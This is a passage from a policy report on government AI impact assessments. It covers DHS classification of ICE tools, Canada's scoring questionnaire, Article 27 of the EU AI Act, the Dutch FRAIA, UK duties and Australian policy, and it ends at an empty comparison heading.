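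A count of zero high-impact uses may also be correct, but it should be checked. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the Small Business Administration's inspector general wanted the agency to classify such uses better.

The Justice Department's silence followed earlier signs of delay. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* found that parts of the department had not finished their assessments and described the work as in progress. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline and relies on agencies to switch off their own systems.

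### Immigration enforcement at Homeland Security

Homeland Security uses AI mostly for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department's January 2026 inventory listed 205 active uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 rated high-impact, 108 rated not high-impact and 46 labeled "presumed but not", meaning the department rebutted the presumption that they were high-impact. The department rebutted that presumption almost as often as it rated a use high-impact.

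The public inventory may be incomplete. In May 2024, it listed 23 AI tools for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the department's agency for arrests and deportations. Records that campaigners obtained through litigation show that ICE had about 42, according to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026). Some of the difference could come from how the two lists count tools, but the department also decides for itself which systems are too sensitive to publish.

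Five tools show how the classification works in practice.

Anduril's Autonomous Surveillance Tower uses cameras to watch stretches of the border. Its software detects moving people, vehicles and animals, estimates whether something is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. The Department of Homeland Security rated the tower not high-impact, reasoning that the software only draws attention to things it has learned to recognize. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) counters that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

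Froude, who works for the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, is right about the dispatch. If agents would not have gone to that spot without the alert, the alert is a principal basis for sending them. It is less clear whether sending them has a "significant effect" on anyone. An agent who arrives can see whether a person is there and must decide what to do, and a simple tripwire would have prompted the same trip. The tower is therefore a borderline case, and the department's one-line answer does not address the dispatch.

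ICE officers use **ELITE** (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), a Palantir tool, to find people to arrest. The DHS entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes generative AI that extracts addresses from messy documents such as warrants and criminal records, giving officers "higher-quality leads". The department rebutted the presumption that the system needs safeguards on the grounds that its output is "limited to normalized address data". Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* describes a much broader tool that uses "confidence scores" to help ICE identify targets and direct enforcement.

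Both descriptions could be accurate. OMB applies its rules only to the part of a system that relies on AI, so the department may have classified only the address extraction. This rule is sensible for a large database with a small AI feature, but in this case it leaves out what officers do with the result. An address can be a principal basis for deciding which home to visit. If the software extracts an old one, officers may turn up at the home of someone who has nothing to do with the case.

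Officers use the **Mobile Fortify** app to photograph a person's face, capture fingerprints without contact or scan an identity document. The app sends the data to CBP systems, which search for matches and return possible identities. It draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), and agents have used it on protesters as well as on suspected undocumented immigrants.

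DHS rated Mobile Fortify high-impact, and OMB requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy a high-impact system. ICE began using Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025. Eight months later, DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry in the January 2026 inventory still listed the impact assessment as "in-progress", along with pre-deployment testing, independent review, monitoring, training, the fail-safe and the appeal process. ICE may have thought that the year's grace for documenting these practices let it finish them later, but unfinished testing can't protect the people officers scanned in the meantime.

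Members of Congress had asked whether anyone tested the app before its release. According to MeriTalk, the department explained that ICE "does not own and did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models, which belong to CBP. ICE could still have tested how well the app worked for its own officers on the street.

The Department of Homeland Security rated ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis tool high-impact and said it became operational in September 2025. In the July 2026 inventory, ICE changed the tool's status back to pilot without giving a reason and deleted all its answers about safeguards, which had read "in-progress". FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) notes that pilots are exempt from the safeguards only if they are limited in scale and duration. The new label would be justified if ICE had reduced its use of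 the tool, but if officers kept using it as before, the change only removed the obligation to finish the safeguards.

From February 2019, ICE used a model called the Hurricane Score to score people in a programme that monitors them in the community while their immigration cases proceed. Scores ran from one to five, with higher scores indicating a greater estimated likelihood of absconding. DHS said in its *Hurricane Score* entry that the score helped officers evaluate thousands of cases quickly.

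One of the model's inputs was the level of monitoring a person was already under. Mackler explains how this can create a feedback loop. Suppose two people have identical histories, but a cautious officer puts one of them under closer supervision. The model then gives that person a higher score, though nothing they did caused the increase, and the next officer may see the score as a reason to tighten supervision again. A reviewer would notice this only if they knew how the model used the earlier decision.

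The department rated Hurricane Score high-impact and gave no reason for retiring it. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it hadn't helped officers as intended.

### Other changes in the July 2026 inventory

Homeland Security published this update three months after OMB's deadline. The department filled in the safeguard sections for most of its high-impact uses but did not explain what protections people had between April and July. It also retired an ICE tool that scored job applicants' résumés, about six months after first using it.

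The department raised one rating, changing the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, a screening tool, to high-impact. The tool's entry now includes information about its safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, took this as evidence that reclassification "can work". He was less happy that the department considered an appeal process not applicable, because he thought the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

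Other ratings went down. CBP downgraded its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool without a justification and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. The department did explain why it downgraded a visa database with facial recognition, describing it as an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision.

The update also disclosed that ICE had been using an AI translation service since June 2025, although the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed. Bowman praised the new entry's detail on the vendor and the risks, but ICE had used the tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public inventory showed this. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE failed to meet even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

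### Does human review make a system low-impact?

When Homeland Security rebuts the presumption that a system is high-impact, it usually argues that the AI only supports a person who makes the decision. For one tool, the department wrote that the results "cannot be utilized as a determining factor for any enforcement action". If this argument were enough, very few government systems would be high-impact, because an official signs off on most serious decisions.

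Under OMB's memorandum, having a human reviewer is not enough to keep a system out of the high-impact category. OMB states that a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision. Human oversight is also one of the seven safeguards required for high-impact systems. If it were enough to exempt a system, an agency could avoid the other six by providing that one.

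OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision. For example, an officer might run a face search only to confirm an identity already established from a passport and fingerprints. The department could then fairly say that the search adds little. The important question is how much the decision depends on the AI's output, and the presence of a human doesn't settle it.

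Homeland Security's own prohibitions may add to the confusion. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reported that a January 2025 directive barred staff from using AI output as the sole basis for enforcement action or for denying benefits. Staff can follow that rule and still use the output as a principal basis. An officer who arrests someone because of a face match and a nervous answer has not relied on the match alone, but the match may well have been the reason he asked the question.

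Froude goes further and argues that people cannot judge independently once they have seen an AI output. This is probably true to some degree, but by that reasoning every output an official reads before a serious decision would be a principal basis for it, and the test would no longer distinguish important tools from trivial ones.

A better justification would describe what else officers look at, how often they reject the output and what would have happened without it. For tools that rank or flag cases, the last point is often decisive, since nobody reviews the cases that the software ranks low or doesn't flag. Das and colleagues found that agencies rated almost half of the triage tools in the 2025 inventory as high-impact. For the others, a person still makes each final decision, but the software influences who gets a quick answer and who gets extra scrutiny.

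The argument also assumes that agencies have enough staff for human review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an Agriculture Department IT official no longer considered this realistic after workforce cuts. An agency that bases a low-impact rating on human review should therefore revisit the rating when it loses reviewers.

### One officer's power to waive any requirement

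Homeland Security revised its AI directive, 139-08, effective September 2026. Most of it resembles the 2025 version, including a ban on improper large-scale surveillance. But *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a new provision that lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions.

This power is much wider than the one in M-25-21, under which an officer can waive only the safeguards for high-impact AI, one system at a time. Bowman told Wilkinson that the directive is not a real rule because it allows its own requirements to be waived. According to Bowman, a waiver under the directive needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and no notice to Congress or the public, and it never expires.

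The one limit is that a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The officer therefore cannot authorize anything illegal, and must still follow OMB's procedure to waive one of the seven practices, including the report to OMB and the public summary. The limit does less to protect the department's own rules. For example, a ban on using AI as the sole basis for enforcement goes beyond M-25-21, so a waiver could lift it unless some other law prevented it. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that a competent officer could explain away most conflicts in a written justification.

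Some flexibility is reasonable, since a department can't foresee every emergency when it writes a prohibition. The department could have allowed exceptions with a short time limit and a second signature from the privacy office. The revision didn't do this, and it also narrowed the chief privacy officer's role from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring only that it complies with them.

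Wilkinson reports that the waiver power exists but mentions no use of it. A $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September 2026 may be an early test. The services could monitor a million people and flag possible crime or fraud in advance. ICE told Wilkinson that its own information office would assess whether any AI in the contract is consistent with the directive.

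## Scoring a system's impact in Canada

Canadian federal departments score a system by filling in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whereas American agencies decide whether a system is high-impact by interpreting a definition. The number of points determines which safeguards a Canadian department must apply. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to publish the results before they use a system on real people.

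### From dams to software

Governments first used impact assessments for the environment. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, a federal agency planning a dam had to study the likely environmental effects, publish a draft and respond to public comments. The agency could still build the dam after finding that it would do harm, but opponents could sue if the study was inadequate.

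In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, proposed something similar for automated decision systems. Agencies would assess their own systems, but would also have to give outside researchers access, take public comments and let people challenge an inadequate assessment.

Canada's directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early draft of the questionnaire, had about 57 questions. Canada adopted the self-assessment and added an expert review for riskier systems, but it left out the public comments and the challenges. A person who is refused a work permit can contest the refusal, but the directive gives them no way to contest the score that determined how much human involvement their case required.

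### How the points add up

The questionnaire has grown since then. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last modified in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or what the department does to manage that risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
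| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, take 15% off the raw score. Otherwise leave it alone.
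3. Divide the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a benefits office scores its fraud model and gets 88 of 169 risk points, or 52%, which puts the model at Level III. If the office has 61 mitigation points, it has 79% of the maximum and the score stays at 88. With 62 points it passes 80%, and the score falls to 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, which is 44%, or Level II. The office may have gained the 62nd point by keeping a log of the times officials overrode the model, which was worth one point in a 2023 version of the form.

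The same discount can move any raw score from 87 to 99 down from Level III to Level II. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version of April 2023, shows what the office gains:

| Requirement | Level III | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A human must make it | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| Approval to operate | The deputy head, the department's top official | None |
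| Staff training | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation |
| Telling the public | A notice and a published description of the system | A notice |
| Plans for an outage | Required | None |
| Peer review | At least one expert | At least one expert |

Peer review stays the same, because the directive requires a second expert only at Level IV. The biggest loss for claimants is the human decision, since at Level II the directive would let the fraud model stop someone's payments without an official looking at the case, unless another law prevented it.

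Lowering a system's impact score for good safeguards is reasonable in principle, because good management makes a system less dangerous. But some of the mitigation points reward departments for obeying rules they must follow anyway. The 2023 form gave two points for having a process for challenging decisions, although the directive requires departments to provide any applicable recourse at every impact level. The cut-off is also abrupt, so a department one point short has a strong incentive to find another question it can answer yes to.

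The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a lower score makes the system look safer. If the benefits office doesn't know the answer to one risk question worth four points, its score falls from 88 to 84, or 49.7%, which puts the model at Level II without any mitigation.

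Departments are supposed to catch this by completing the questionnaire at the start of design, when many answers really are unknown, and again just before launch. They publish the second version. The process still relies on someone going back to find the missing answers.

### Who signs and who checks

The person responsible is the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, or another official whom the deputy head names. As in the United States, this person probably wants the system. The guidance recommends a team with expertise in several fields, and departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage. Departments must have evidence for their answers ready in case someone asks, but they don't have to attach it.

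Peer review is the main outside check before launch for systems at Level II and above. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a reviewer first checks the answers against the available information to confirm the impact level. If the answers look wrong, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. This gives the reviewer real power, and a good reviewer would notice if a department had answered "unknown" because it was convenient.

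But the department chooses the reviewer, checks for conflicts of interest, supplies the documents and publishes the report or a summary. It can reject recommendations if it gives its reasons, and the guide only encourages it to publish its response. Reviewers may come from other departments, and the guide warns that two departments reviewing each other's work could look biased.

The immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), describes one such review in its *Peer review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. Data scientists from the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, reviewed the model by reading documents from IRCC, including the impact assessment. They were outside the programme and had relevant skills, which is more than the American rules require. However, reading documents can show that a department planned its tests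 properly without showing that the model works.

A department that ignores the directive answers to the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, and to the Secretariat that serves it. The 2023 text allowed the board to take any measure it considered appropriate within the limits of the Financial Administration Act, and referred to a separate framework of consequences for institutions and individuals. The directive set no fine for a missing assessment and did not require a department to switch the system off. The Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, advises departments and oversees compliance. It is a central body within the executive and has discretion over how strictly to enforce the directive.

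It is hard to find a case where the directive forced a department to change course. In *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament, IRCC stated that nobody had ever found it or any of its employees in breach of the directive, and that it had received a perfect score on compliance in the government's latest management review. This may mean that IRCC followed the rules, or that nobody examined it very closely.

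### What changed in 2025

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat itself seems to have thought that checking was too weak. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify departmental compliance" and led to the amendments of June 2025.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out the proposals line by line. The responsible official would have to complete and approve the assessment. Before launch, the official would also send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of these reports and could recommend action to departments. Departments would also have to record complaints and each time staff override a system, and use these records to fix problems.

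Current guidance confirms the new approval duty and mentions a second reporting requirement, where the old directive had one. These changes give the Secretariat more information and identify who is responsible for a misleading answer. But the decision still rests with the official who runs the programme, who certifies its system. Under the proposal, the Secretariat could make recommendations but not issue orders.

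Another proposal was to end the exemption for agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. A June 2025 guide to the directive's scope no longer names them among the excluded institutions. The Secretariat also wanted to drop the duty to release custom source code, arguing that no such duty applied to other government software. The duty had exceptions, but it gave outsiders a rare chance to check a department's description of a system against its code.

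### How many systems have an assessment

Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). Canada's first register listed 409 AI systems, roughly 160 of which were in production. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* (2022) reported more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20.

The large gap between the register and the list of assessments isn't a compliance rate. Most of the registered systems serve government staff, and a chatbot that helps employees find a form needs no assessment because it makes no decision about anyone. The directive also covers simple rule-based tools that may not count as AI and so may not be in the register. The two lists aren't linked. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Teresa Scassa noted that only some assessments were on the government's portal, and suggested that register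 entries link to them or at least indicate whether a system has had one.

Assessments are easier to count for a single department. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine immigration tools that automate part of a decision, and eight have a completed assessment. That is a good record, and IRCC told Parliament that it had published more assessments than any other department.

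The ninth tool handles electronic travel authorizations, which many visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying to Canada. Unlike most of the assessed tools, it can fully approve an application without an officer. IRCC does not have to assess it because it predates the rule. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports that the government has used AI for decades, so other systems are probably exempt for the same reason. Using an exempt system on a new group of people would count as a significant modification and bring it under the directive.

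IRCC also lists four tools that sort applications and assign them to officers, including one for study permits, as not requiring an assessment because they neither make nor recommend a decision. This is debatable, since the Government of Canada's scope guide covers systems that support a decision at any point in the process, unless they only apply plain legal criteria. IRCC describes the tools' rules only as "developed by officers", so an outsider can't tell whether they go beyond such criteria.

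Officers review the flags from the border agency's name-matching tool, but its register entry doesn't describe how. The guide lists "fuzzy matching" for an officer as an example of what the directive covers, so the tool looks like a candidate for assessment unless it is too old or counts as a national security system. The directive excludes both kinds of system, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of it as they can. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, while the federal government has more than 200 organisations. A covered department can also ask an internal architecture board for an exception.

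Late assessments are a smaller problem than they used to be. IRCC launched a tool for spousal applications in spring 2021 and published the assessment on 5 August. According to its *Question Period Note*, IRCC had been using a learned model to sort visitor visa applications from China and India since 2018. It published an assessment in January 2022, the month it extended the method to every other country. The accompanying peer review was from 2018, before the directive, and IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

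These delays were not necessarily breaches. Departments did not have to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch until the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) required it. Some reviews may still be missing. On the Open Government Portal, the keywords for several immigration assessments include "Peer Review", but those for in-Canada work permits and study permit extensions do not. Keywords are weak evidence, but readers can use them to decide where to look first.

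### One immigration assessment, answer by answer

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that sort applications from people already in Canada who want to extend a work permit or get one after graduating. If an application is routine, the tools mark the applicant as eligible. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers matters like criminal records and security, and makes the final decision. If an application isn't routine, an officer does the whole assessment and makes the decision. The tools use rules that staff wrote, with no machine learning, and they cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

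The raw score was 52 and the mitigation score 35, too low for a discount. The result was Level II.

Twenty-two of the 52 points came from questions about data. IRCC received four points each for using personal information, combining several sources and connecting to other computer systems. It received another four because one part of the department built the tools and another uses them, the same number it received for saying that the stakes of the decisions are very high.

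The next questions on the form cover how the decision will affect people's rights, their dignity and privacy, their health, their economic interests and the environment. IRCC answered "little to no impact" to all five, scoring one point for each. It reasoned that the tools only sort and approve, so they can't hurt anybody. IRCC could rate the decision's stakes as very high and its impact as almost none because it answered the stakes question about the permit and the other five about the software.

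The reasoning is partly right. An officer can still stop an application that gets a wrongly favourable result, and applications that aren't routine get the same review that every application got before. But officers see how the tools sorted each application. IRCC tells them that the categories give "no guidance whatsoever on client risk level", yet known admissibility concerns are among the criteria for sorting. An officer who knows this could reasonably treat a complex file with more suspicion.

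IRCC monitors whether officers reach the same favourable conclusions as the tools. This should catch applicants the tools approve by mistake, but it might not catch people with simple applications who repeatedly end up in the slow queue. If those people mostly came from one country, that would be the kind of harm an impact assessment is meant to find.

Other answers are technically defensible but not very informative. IRCC said the algorithm is not a trade secret, which added no points to its score, but said elsewhere in the form that it may withhold the rules from the public to protect the immigration system. It claimed credit for testing data for bias, documenting data problems, analysing the data by gender and other characteristics, and managing outdated data, but said that none of the four was public. It had done two smaller privacy reviews but not a full privacy impact assessment.

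The assessment also describes a web notice that IRCC had published on the day the tools went live, so either the tools were already running when IRCC finished the form or someone wrote the description in advance.

A newer assessment, which IRCC published in November 2025 for study permit extensions, suggests that the department has learned from experience. According to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025), the officers handling these applications don't know the tool's rules and receive no information about its analysis, which should make them less likely to read something into it. The department also plans to compare error rates between demographic groups. The raw score was 58 and the mitigation score was 69, which is enough for the discount, but the tool is at Level II with or without it.

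### Does the score measure impact?

Defenders of the questionnaire have a good case. It costs little and covers simple rule-based software that American inventories leave out. A department also can't avoid it by saying that an officer makes the final decision. In the United States, the Justice Department used a single sentence to explain 32 exemptions. A Canadian official who wanted an undeserved low rating would have to give misleading answers to a series of specific questions, sign them and publish them. Every criticism of the work permit assessment above depends on answers that IRCC published.

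The defence is more convincing on transparency than on the score itself. All seven assessments that IRCC had published by late September 2023 gave a rating of Level II, whether the tool used machine learning or fixed rules and whether it handled tourists or refugees' sponsors. The tools have a lot in common, so Level II may be right for all of them. Scores elsewhere do vary. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine-learning tool for employment insurance scored 30 points and was rated Level I, which meant no peer review and no notice to claimants.

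The weights raise more doubt. The impact questions are worth 52 of the 169 points, or 31%. A system with the worst possible answer to every one of them and no other points would be at Level II.

The work permit tools provide a more realistic test. IRCC's answers scored 20 points in the impact section and 32 in the rest of the form. Raising the impact score to 52, the maximum on the current form, would treat the tools as doing severe and lasting damage to everyone they affected. The total would then be 84 points, or 49.7%, which is still Level II, where the directive does not require a human to make the final decision. The test is rough because it mixes two versions of the form, and the newer one might add points elsewhere. But the result comes from the form's weights, so a department could get it even if it answered every question honestly.

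The Secretariat could keep the questionnaire and fix this by setting a minimum impact level for any system whose effects on rights or income are very high, whatever its score on data.

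## Impact assessments compared across countries

Canada is unusual in turning an impact assessment into a score. Most other governments that want agencies to assess their AI ask for written answers, and the Dutch tool is designed for discussion. Without a score, a benefits office can't avoid a safeguard by changing its result by one point. However, a worrying answer doesn't automatically trigger a safeguard, whereas a Level III score in Canada does.

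### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" AI. Annex III lists the areas of use that count as high-risk, including public benefits, policing, and migration and border control. Article 27 requires certain deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they use it.

The current legal text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services to do an assessment for every area in Annex III except critical infrastructure, such as water supply. A company that runs a job centre for the state therefore has the same duty as a ministry. Banks and insurers must also do an assessment when they use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

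The agency doesn't have to carry out an impact assessment if the supplier concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system falls within a listed area. The supplier must document its reasoning, show it to authorities on request, and register the system. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, such as a model that scores claimants for fraud.

For such a model, the benefits office would have to describe:

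1. how it will use the model in its own work;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. which people and groups the model is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the supplier has told the office;
5. how people will oversee the model;
6. what the office will do if the harm happens, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

Article 27 does not require the office to consider whether it should use the model at all, or whether random checks would work as well. The office could comply by writing that the model may flag foreign-born claimants too often and describing a complaints desk, then switch the model on the next day. It might still be breaking discrimination law.

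The office must then send its completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 doesn't require the office to wait for a reply, or the authority to give one. The office may not have to notify the authority if the authority has allowed the system into use without the normal conformity checks, which it can do for exceptional reasons such as public security.

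Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment. For policing, migration and border control, they register in a non-public section and omit the summary. The public could therefore read a summary for a welfare system but not for a system that helps border guards decide whom to question.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, an office can rely on an earlier assessment or one the supplier has done. It must update the information if it "considers" that something has changed, so an office that retrains its model every year decides for itself whether its earlier answers are still accurate.

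### The new timetable

Article 27 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus. The EU said it did so because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up their authorities. ECNL, a European civil society group, objected in *AI Omnibus* that suppliers would probably rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date.

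If a high-risk system intended for public authorities was on the market or in use before the duties begin, its suppliers and users have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. A recital to the Omnibus extends this grace period to later copies of the same unchanged model. A benefits office that buys a 2026 fraud model in 2028 could therefore argue that it has until 2030 to write its assessment.

How Article 27 applies to systems already in use is less clear. It covers only first use, so an office that began using a model in 2025 might argue that it never has to assess that model. The 2030 deadline makes little sense on that reading, because it exists to bring old public-sector systems under the Act's obligations. But the text leaves room for the argument, and an agency with a problematic old model has an incentive to make it.

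The Omnibus also lets agencies reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, has drafted a template based on the six items above. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the public can comment until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will try the template on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version.

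The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations developing or using AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. In interviews for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), one professional who had already assessed risks to rights complained that "there is no accepted methodology" and was waiting for official guidance. Another worried about intruding on a different team's work. A third said their organisation used opposing teams to probe AI systems for risks to rights and develop fixes.

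The delay may produce better assessments if agencies use the time to practise, but the people whom their systems flag in 2026 and 2027 won't benefit. Adams and colleagues attribute to the AI Act about two-thirds of the enforceable AI protections that countries have gained since the first edition of their index. Such a count can include protections long before they take effect, as with Article 27.

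### The Dutch discussion

The Netherlands has the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. It provides questions for a structured discussion among the people working on an algorithm. The organisation that wants the algorithm is responsible for holding the discussion. The law does not generally require agencies to use the assessment.

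The original version has four parts, in which participants discuss why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and method it relies on, how staff will use the output, and which fundamental rights it affects. If the fraud model used claimants' postcodes, the group would use the last part to identify the rights at stake, probably privacy and equal treatment, and look for laws that specifically protect them. It would judge how serious the interference is and whether postcodes help to find fraud. Then it would consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the fraud the office expects to find justifies the harm.

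Article 27 omits those last questions, so the Dutch tool is more demanding in substance than the EU duty, although it has much less legal force. It also covers more systems. *AI in the public sector*, by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, notes that IAMA applies to any algorithm that may affect fundamental rights, including simple rule-based ones that do not count as AI. The February 2026 update aligned IAMA with the AI Act.

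Between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, government bodies tried FRAIA on 15 of their algorithms. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) collects the lessons. Digital Government's *FRAIA Useful Tool for Human Rights Conversation* (2024) reports that participants often came away with a good impression despite earlier scepticism. They liked hearing legal, ethical and technical views in one discussion. Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* adds that some found the process time-consuming and some questions less relevant.

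The approval is weak evidence that the tool protects anyone, although the scepticism beforehand makes it more convincing. Utrecht University designed the tool and helped to run the trials and write the report. The praise came from the professionals who took part, and a claimant might have judged the same discussion differently. A discussion can also go well without leading to any change in the algorithm.

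The interior ministry later hired the consultants Hooghiemstra & Partners to evaluate completed assessments. They describe IAMA as an instrument for decision-making as well as discussion. But the organisation that wants the algorithm makes the decision, and nobody outside has to approve it. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* presents a model that makes the decision more visible. After assessing and reducing the risks, the organisation explicitly decides whether to deploy the system, reports publicly and then monitors the results.

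### Two British assessments

Britain has no general law requiring an AI impact assessment. Agencies instead work under two older duties, which apply whether or not a system counts as AI.

The UK General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people. A fraud model that profiles thousands of claimants and leads to serious decisions about them would require an assessment. A benefits office using such a model must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and say how it will reduce them. It must also seek advice from its data protection officer, whom public authorities are generally required to appoint. Similar rules cover the police.

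If a high risk remains despite the office's safeguards, the office must consult the data protection regulator before it starts processing the data. The regulator can give advice or ban the processing, which is a stronger outside check than anything in Article 27. But the office itself judges how much risk remains, so it doesn't have to consult the regulator if it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that its safeguards have reduced the risk to "medium".

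The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left this assessment in place. An earlier bill, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, would have replaced it with a lighter one. The 2025 Act did relax the rule on fully automated decisions, which are made without meaningful human involvement. Previously, organisations could make such decisions, where they had serious effects on someone, only in limited circumstances, such as when a law authorised it. The Act allows many more of them, provided that people can learn about them, comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

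Because the law now rules out fewer automated decisions in advance, the impact assessment matters more. Its supporters may not welcome this, since more now depends on whether the agency that wants to automate finds the risks in its own plan.

The other duty comes from the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity when they carry out their functions. In England, they usually show this with an equality impact assessment, although the Act does not require a document of that name. Scotland and Wales have more specific rules on assessing policies and publishing results. An equality assessment should start with unequal error rates, which may be a side issue in a data protection assessment.

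Courts enforce the equality duty when someone sues, and they can overturn a decision if the authority didn't properly consider equality. In *Bridges*, the 2020 case on live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found fault with a police force's assessments under both equality and data protection law. People can sue only if they know about the system, and neither law requires English agencies to publish every assessment.

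### Australia's AI policy

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital policy for the federal government, updated its policy on the responsible use of AI, effective 15 December 2025. The first version, from 2024, required agencies to name accountable officials and publish general statements about their use of AI. The update phases in an impact assessment for individual uses that meet certain criteria. The criteria include whether the AI will materially influence administrative decisions and whether the public will deal with it directly.

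In Australia, an official in the agency that proposes to use AI first rates the risks. If they are all low, the agency can stop there. Otherwise it completes a longer assessment of matters such as fairness, reliability, privacy and people's ability to contest decisions, which another official in the agency approves. High-risk uses need oversight from a senior executive or a governance board, and the agency must tell the Digital Transformation Agency about them. Each agency keeps an internal register of the uses covered by the government's AI policy.

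This gives the central agency some idea of where the dangerous systems are, but the public gets little more than the general statements. The policy is also an administrative instruction, not a statute. It exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, and because it covers only AI, it could exclude a simple debt formula.

Since 2018, a binding privacy code has required Australian federal agencies to assess the privacy impact of projects with a high privacy risk and to publish a register of those assessments. Journalists can use the register to find out which assessments exist and then request them.

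### The assessments side by side

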